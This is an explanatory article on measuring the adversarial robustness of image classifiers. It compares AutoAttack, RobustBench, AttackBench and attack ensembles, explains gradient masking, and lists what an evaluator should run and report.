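| 7, 8, 9 | Fails | Fails | No |
| 10 | Already wrong | Already wrong | Not needed |

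Attack A alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and B alone gives 60%. The right score counts every image on which at least one attack succeeds. These are images 1 to 5, which leaves four images and a robust accuracy of 40%. The true figure is 30%, because the model can also be fooled on image 6, but both attacks missed it. The evaluator can't tell image 6 apart from images 7 to 9 using these results.

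B is the weaker attack, yet it lowers the score by ten points. If it had broken only images 3 and 4, it would have added nothing. A new attack's contribution therefore depends on which images it breaks, so CGD can be worth running alongside Auto-PGD even where its net lead is tiny.

An attack gives an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy, and a proof of robustness gives a lower bound. Croce and Hein tested an MNIST model whose developers had verified that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. The attacks left it at 93.96%, so no future attack can lower that figure by more than 0.64 points. Few defences have such a tight guarantee. In 2020, Croce and Hein judged that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

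Upper bounds on robust accuracy are an unreliable basis for ranking defences. If the attacks leave one defence at 60% accuracy and another at 55%, the first could still be less robust, because the attacks may have missed more adversarial examples for it.

### Why one random target is not enough

In their main experiments, Lin and colleagues assign each CIFAR-10 image a single random target label. If that attack fails, the image may still be vulnerable, because the attacker might reach one of the other eight wrong labels.

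Croce and Hein tested models from four of the same papers, probably the same networks. At 8/255, CGD produced its randomly chosen target label on about 25% of images for Ding's model and 11% for Hendrycks's. Attacks that could succeed with any wrong label did so on about 43% and 32%. The second rate is 1.7 times the first for Ding's model and 2.9 times for Hendrycks's, so no fixed factor converts a targeted success rate into robust accuracy.

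A higher targeted success rate may not lower robust accuracy at all. If an attack can already make the model misclassify an image as a frog, also making the model misclassify it as a dog does not add to the set of images that the model misclassifies under attack.

Targeted attacks are still useful for measuring robust accuracy if the evaluator tries many targets and counts any misclassification. Croce and Hein compared untargeted Auto-PGD, with five random starts, against a version that targeted nine wrong classes in turn. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On Ding's model, it lowered measured robust accuracy from 50.26% to 41.74%. Some of the targeted version's advantage may come from extra computation, because it used nine runs rather than five.

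### AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking

Croce and Hein built these findings into AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, in one untargeted run
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, against nine classes
- FAB, also against nine classes
- Square Attack, which alters randomly chosen squares of the image and uses the model's scores but no gradients, for up to 5,000 queries

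The first three attacks run for 100 iterations each time. The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image. They include every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defence papers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one model, and the drop exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations each.

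The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for three of the CIFAR-10 models. The budget is 8/255 for the first two and 0.031, nearly the same, for the third.

| Model | Original paper | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and co-authors | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
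| Xiao and co-authors | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Accuracy under the union of attacks is 0.01 points below the best single attack on Carmon's model and 2.17 points below it on Wang and Zhang's. Across the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at 8/255, the gap was less than 0.1 points on 14 and more than one point on four. AutoAttack also cut the original papers' figures for those four by 23 to 40 points. Attacks that break very different images may be a sign that some of them are failing badly.

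Targeted DLR was the most dependable component. It was less than 12 points behind the best attack on every model, while each of the other three was at least 59 points behind on at least one model. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

RobustBench ranks models by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Croce and colleagues report evaluations of more than 120 models, and *VanillaBench* describes the leaderboard as the most widely used benchmark of its kind. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), each entry also lists the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest that any evaluation has found. A stronger attack can therefore correct an entry without changing the standard test.

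### Comparing attacks on equal terms

AutoAttack uses a fixed set of attacks to compare models, while the AttackBench benchmark compares attacks on a shared set of models. Cinà and colleagues, who created AttackBench, argue that papers proposing new attacks tend to use different models, settings and amounts of computation, which can favour the new attack.

AttackBench gives each attack 2,000 queries per image, enough for 1,000 iterations with one forward and one backward pass each. It wraps the model in code that counts the passes. Once an attack has used up its queries, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the search can't make further progress. AttackBench keeps the smallest successful perturbation the attack found, even if the attack's own code would have returned a larger one found later.

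AttackBench runs a fixed-budget attack at up to ten values of ε to get a smallest distance for each image. Under ℓ∞, it starts at 1/255, doubles or halves ε until it has one success and one failure, and then narrows the gap by binary search. The runs share the 2,000 queries.

The optimality score compares an attack's results with the smallest perturbation that any tested attack found for each image. Plotting robust accuracy against ε gives a curve that falls as the budget grows, and a stronger attack leaves less area under it. Let ρ be ordinary accuracy and ε₀ the budget at which the combined attacks break every image. Then

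optimality = (ρε₀ − area for this attack) / (ρε₀ − area for the combined attacks).

Suppose the best known distances for four correctly classified images are 2, 4, 6 and 8 levels. Then ε₀ is 8, and the area under the combined curve is the average distance, 5. If one attack finds distances of 3, 4, 7 and 10, its area up to ε₀ is (3 + 4 + 7 + 8)/4 = 5.5, with the 10 counted as 8. Its score is (8 − 5.5)/(8 − 5), or 83%.

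If we add a fifth image for which every attack needs 40 levels, ε₀ rises to 40 and the score becomes (40 − 12.8)/(40 − 12), or 97%, even though the attack is no better than before. A few very robust images can therefore push all the scores towards 100%. The score suits comparisons on the same models, but small gaps between scores near 100% may correspond to larger differences at a particular ε.

Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations, taken from six software libraries and from the attacks' original authors, on five CIFAR-10 and four ImageNet models. They ran only untargeted attacks and used the default settings. (They give the total as 815 experiments, but their breakdown adds up to 650.)

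Under ℓ∞, the targeted form of Auto-PGD ranked first on both datasets, with scores of 97.6% on CIFAR-10 and 99.2% on ImageNet. It aims at several classes but counts any misclassification. Ordinary Auto-PGD was just behind on CIFAR-10, at 97.5%, and PDPGD came second on ImageNet, at 98.2%. For the other distances:

- σ-zero, an attack designed to change as few values as possible, led under ℓ0 on both datasets.
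- DDN led under ℓ2 on both, level with Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10.
- PDPGD led under ℓ1 on CIFAR-10 and Auto-PGD on ImageNet.

Versions of the same attack could differ much more than the leading attacks differed from each other. On ImageNet under ℓ∞, Auto-PGD scored 97% in one library and 39.1% in its original code. Cinà and colleagues note that the library used the DLR loss by default, while the original code used cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, another library's version scored about 26%, compared with 90.9% for the original. That library's version made five random starts instead of one and ran out of queries before it could try smaller budgets.

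They also count five programming errors and describe three, all of which stop an attack from running properly. One implementation crashes unless all its starting images are misclassified, and the other two read past the end of an array. Unlike a crash, a poor default setting can inflate a defence's robust accuracy without anyone noticing.

CGD isn't in AttackBench's list of attacks, so its score is unknown. Developers can submit results for new attacks, so CGD's untargeted version could be added. But AttackBench uses one default configuration of each attack for every model, while Lin and colleagues tuned CGD for each defence.

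### Ensembles and whole curves

No attack in AttackBench reached 100%, so each one did worse than another attack on at least some images. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* had replaced AutoAttack's hand-picked combination of attacks with an automatic search, but only for a single ε. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) extend the idea to the whole curve over ε by combining minimum-norm attacks.

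The method starts with an empty ensemble and a limit on the total queries per image. At each step it either adds an attack or gives more queries to one it already has, choosing the change with the largest gain in optimality per query. For example, it would choose a change that adds 3 points for 100 queries over one that adds 4 points for 200. It stops when it reaches the query limit or no change helps.

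Scionis and colleagues used 17 defences to build attack ensembles with 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, then tested the ensembles on 13 other defences, with 1,000 images per model. Under ℓ∞, the largest ensemble uses most of its queries on random restarts of PDPGD and of a minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. The table compares the 12,000-query ensembles with AutoAttack on those 13 defences. The usual ε is the one evaluators normally use with AutoAttack.

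| Distance | As good or better over the whole curve | As good or better at the usual ε | Average robust accuracy at the usual ε, relative to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 13 of 13 | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points lower |
| ℓ2 | 12 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points lower |
| ℓ∞ | 10 of 13 | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points higher |

The ensembles are clearly useful under ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack at the usual ε on all 13 defences. Under ℓ∞, four of the five successes at the usual ε were ties, one of them on a model with no robust accuracy. AutoAttack also used fewer queries under ℓ∞. The number ranged from 192 per image on the model with no robust accuracy to 6,691 on one of the most robust, presumably because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once it has broken it.

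The whole-curve comparison may slightly favour the ensembles. AutoAttack gives a result for one ε at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten values of ε and drew straight lines between the results. If the real curve falls below those lines, AutoAttack is stronger than its score indicates.

Measuring accuracy over a range of perturbation budgets can also change which defence looks best. Under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, CIFAR-10 models from Cui and co-authors and from Wang and co-authors tied at 67.8% accuracy, and one from Gowal and co-authors came third at 66.5%. Scionis and colleagues also rank defences by the area under the curve of accuracy against budget, as a share of the area that an ideal combination of all the tested defences would have. Gowal's model comes first by that measure, with 87.7% against 83.8% and 83.7% for the other two, so it must be more robust at other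 budgets. But it ranks in the bottom half under ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ2.

Rankings changed substantially with ε. Under ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places over the budgets tested, and under ℓ∞ all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two. Some of those budgets are far from the usual ones, so not every change matters to a reader interested in one particular ε. The area measure still depends on a choice of budgets, because it gives equal weight to every ε up to a limit set by the most robust images.

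The main limit is that optimality is measured only against the attacks in the pool. If A and B from the ten-image example were the whole pool, their union would score 100% and image 6 would still count as robust. The pool in *Adversarial Frontiers* contains only gradient-based attacks, and CGD isn't among them. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge both the dependence on the pool and the lack of gradient-free attacks.

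The same limit applies to a shortcut they propose. They say an evaluator can reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, since more queries would only lower the new defence's curve further. That is right if the established defence's curve stays where it is, but a better attack could lower that curve too, perhaps by more.

### When gradients mislead the attack

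A defence can also raise measured robust accuracy by making adversarial examples harder to find without removing them. Suppose a defender rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 8 levels before the image reaches the toy classifier. The original image is still classified as a cat. Rounding erases a very small change to any pixel, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the image unchanged. But the earlier perturbation of +8, −8, +8 and −8 levels still works. After rounding, the pixels differ from the original by +7, −6, +8 and −5 levels, and dog gains 67/255 ≈ 0.26, more than the 0.2 needed.

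Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, distinguishes three causes:

- A step such as rounding, or numerical instability, makes the gradient missing or wrong.
- Randomness in the network or in its input makes the gradient change from one calculation to the next.
- Repeated passes through a network, each feeding the next, make the gradient explode or vanish.

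In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed security against white-box attacks without offering a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the researchers presented ways to get round each type. If a defence uses randomness, an attack can average many gradients before each step. Croce and Hein later averaged 20 and lowered one randomised defence's accuracy under attack from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

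*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) explains that it is a warning sign when an attack without gradients succeeds where attacks with gradients fail. In the AutoAttack table, FAB, which uses gradients, left Xiao's model at its ordinary accuracy of 79.28%, while Square Attack, which doesn't, cut it to 20.44%. But a small gap doesn't mean that a defence is worthless. Square Attack beat the best gradient attack by two points on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, but robust accuracy was still 88.5%.

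The absence of warning signs of gradient obfuscation is weak evidence that a defence is sound. Researchers often check for five such signs and accept a defence that shows none, but Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the five don't cover every case and so can't serve as a conclusive test.

The problem still arises. Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, trained image classifiers by reward. The network samples a label, or half the time picks one at random, and earns a reward if the label is correct. The table gives the percentage accuracy of a six-layer network on CIFAR-10.

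| Test | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.74 | 88.50 |
| PGD | 5.00 | 55.77 |
| AutoAttack's four attacks | 11.6 | 11.96 |
| PGD examples made on an ordinary network | 5.81 | 8.29 |

The AutoAttack runs may use a different budget from the PGD runs, so the figures are comparable across each row but not down the columns. (Zou and colleagues list a figure for each of the four attacks. The figures never rise from one attack to the next, so they are probably running totals, and the table uses the last.)

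Reinforcement learning seems to make the network about eleven times as accurate under PGD, but the advantage almost disappears under AutoAttack. The last row shows that perturbations found on an ordinary network also fool the reward-trained one, so adversarial examples existed that PGD had failed to find. An evaluator who counted an input as a failure if either PGD or the transferred example fooled the network would report an accuracy of at most 8.29%.

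Zou and colleagues trace PGD's failure to two properties of the gradient. Successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary network but about −0.2 on the reward-trained one, so PGD kept reversing direction. The reward-trained network's gradients were also shorter, with a length of about 0.1 compared with 0.6 on the ordinary network. The changes in direction seem to explain the failure better, because their PGD divides each gradient by its length and so takes a full step however small the gradient is.

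The size of the PGD budget was itself a reason for suspicion. It was 7.0 under ℓ2, which is 14 times the usual 0.5 and enough to change all 3,072 input values by about 32 levels each. If a network keeps 56% accuracy under perturbations that large, either it is extraordinarily robust or the attack is failing to find its adversarial examples.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave a more credible result. The combined network kept 32.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 19.55% for adversarial training alone. On examples transferred from an ordinary network, it kept 30.88%, compared with 9.53%. Transferred examples are made without the defended network's gradients, so at least part of that gain is probably real. Zou and colleagues note that attacks designed for such networks might still expose more weaknesses, and that the gain over adversarial training was smaller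 in some tests on harder datasets.

CGD does not avoid this problem, because it follows the same gradients as PGD. Adam's averaging might help when successive gradients point in opposite directions, but where the gradient of the classification loss is zero, as in the rounding example, that loss gives CGD no direction to move in.

### What an evaluator should run and report

For an image classifier with an ℓ∞ budget, a reasonable procedure is:

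1. State the distance, the budget and whether images must fit the 8-bit grid, then measure ordinary accuracy.
2. Run AutoAttack with its standard settings, so that others can compare the result with published ones.
3. Add an attack that searches differently, such as CGD. Aim at every wrong class if there are few enough, and choose the settings on images outside the test set.
4. Test without the model's gradients, using Square Attack with more queries and examples transferred from an ordinary network of the same design.
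5. Adapt the attacks to the defence. If the model uses randomness, average the gradients. If it has a step that blocks them, compute the gradient through a smooth substitute.
6. Repeat the tests at larger budgets until accuracy reaches zero. If it levels off first, the attacks are failing.
7. Count an image as robust only if the model classified it correctly to begin with and every attack failed.

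The report should give the combined figure, the result of each attack, and the number of images that only that attack broke. It should also state the number of test images, the queries used, the settings and the code version, because AttackBench found large differences between implementations. Publishing the successful adversarial images lets a later evaluator add another attack without repeating the earlier ones.

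When an attack fails, evaluators should examine how it failed. A convergence test can show whether the search stopped too early, but if the gradient is wrongly zero, as in the rounding example, a search that never moved will pass the test.

### When one or two per cent changes the verdict

A gain in attack successes affects the verdict on a defence only through the change in robust accuracy. On Carmon's model, AutoAttack breaks about 30% of the images. An attack that broke 2% more images than AutoAttack would lower robust accuracy by 0.6 points, from 59.5% to 58.9%. The untargeted gains reported for CGD, of 0.3% to 2%, are measured against the best single attack, so another part of AutoAttack may already break several of the extra images.

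A drop of that size doesn't change whether adversarial training works or whether the model is safe against a determined attacker. A model that fails on 40% of images has the same practical problem as one that fails on 41%. An attack that is only this much stronger also won't expose a defence with misleading gradients. The error in the measured robustness of such a defence is often tens of points, and correcting it takes a different kind of attack.

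A small drop in measured robust accuracy can matter when someone has set a threshold. If a buyer requires 59% robust accuracy, Carmon's model passes at 59.5% but fails at 58.9%. Sampling error can't explain the difference on the tested images, because each extra successful attack has been checked. Both figures are less certain for new images, since the standard error near 60% is about 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 1.5 points with 1,000.

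Close rankings are the other case. A developer who claims that a new training method adds one point of robust accuracy needs attacks that measure the true robust accuracy of both the old and new models to within a point. The improvement remains if a stronger attack lowers both models' accuracy by a point, but disappears if it lowers only the new model's. At the top of the CIFAR-10 ranking in *Adversarial Frontiers*, the models from Cui and Wang tie at 67.8% under AutoAttack, and the 12,000-query ensemble puts them one image apart. An attack that breaks one more image on one of them would decide the order.
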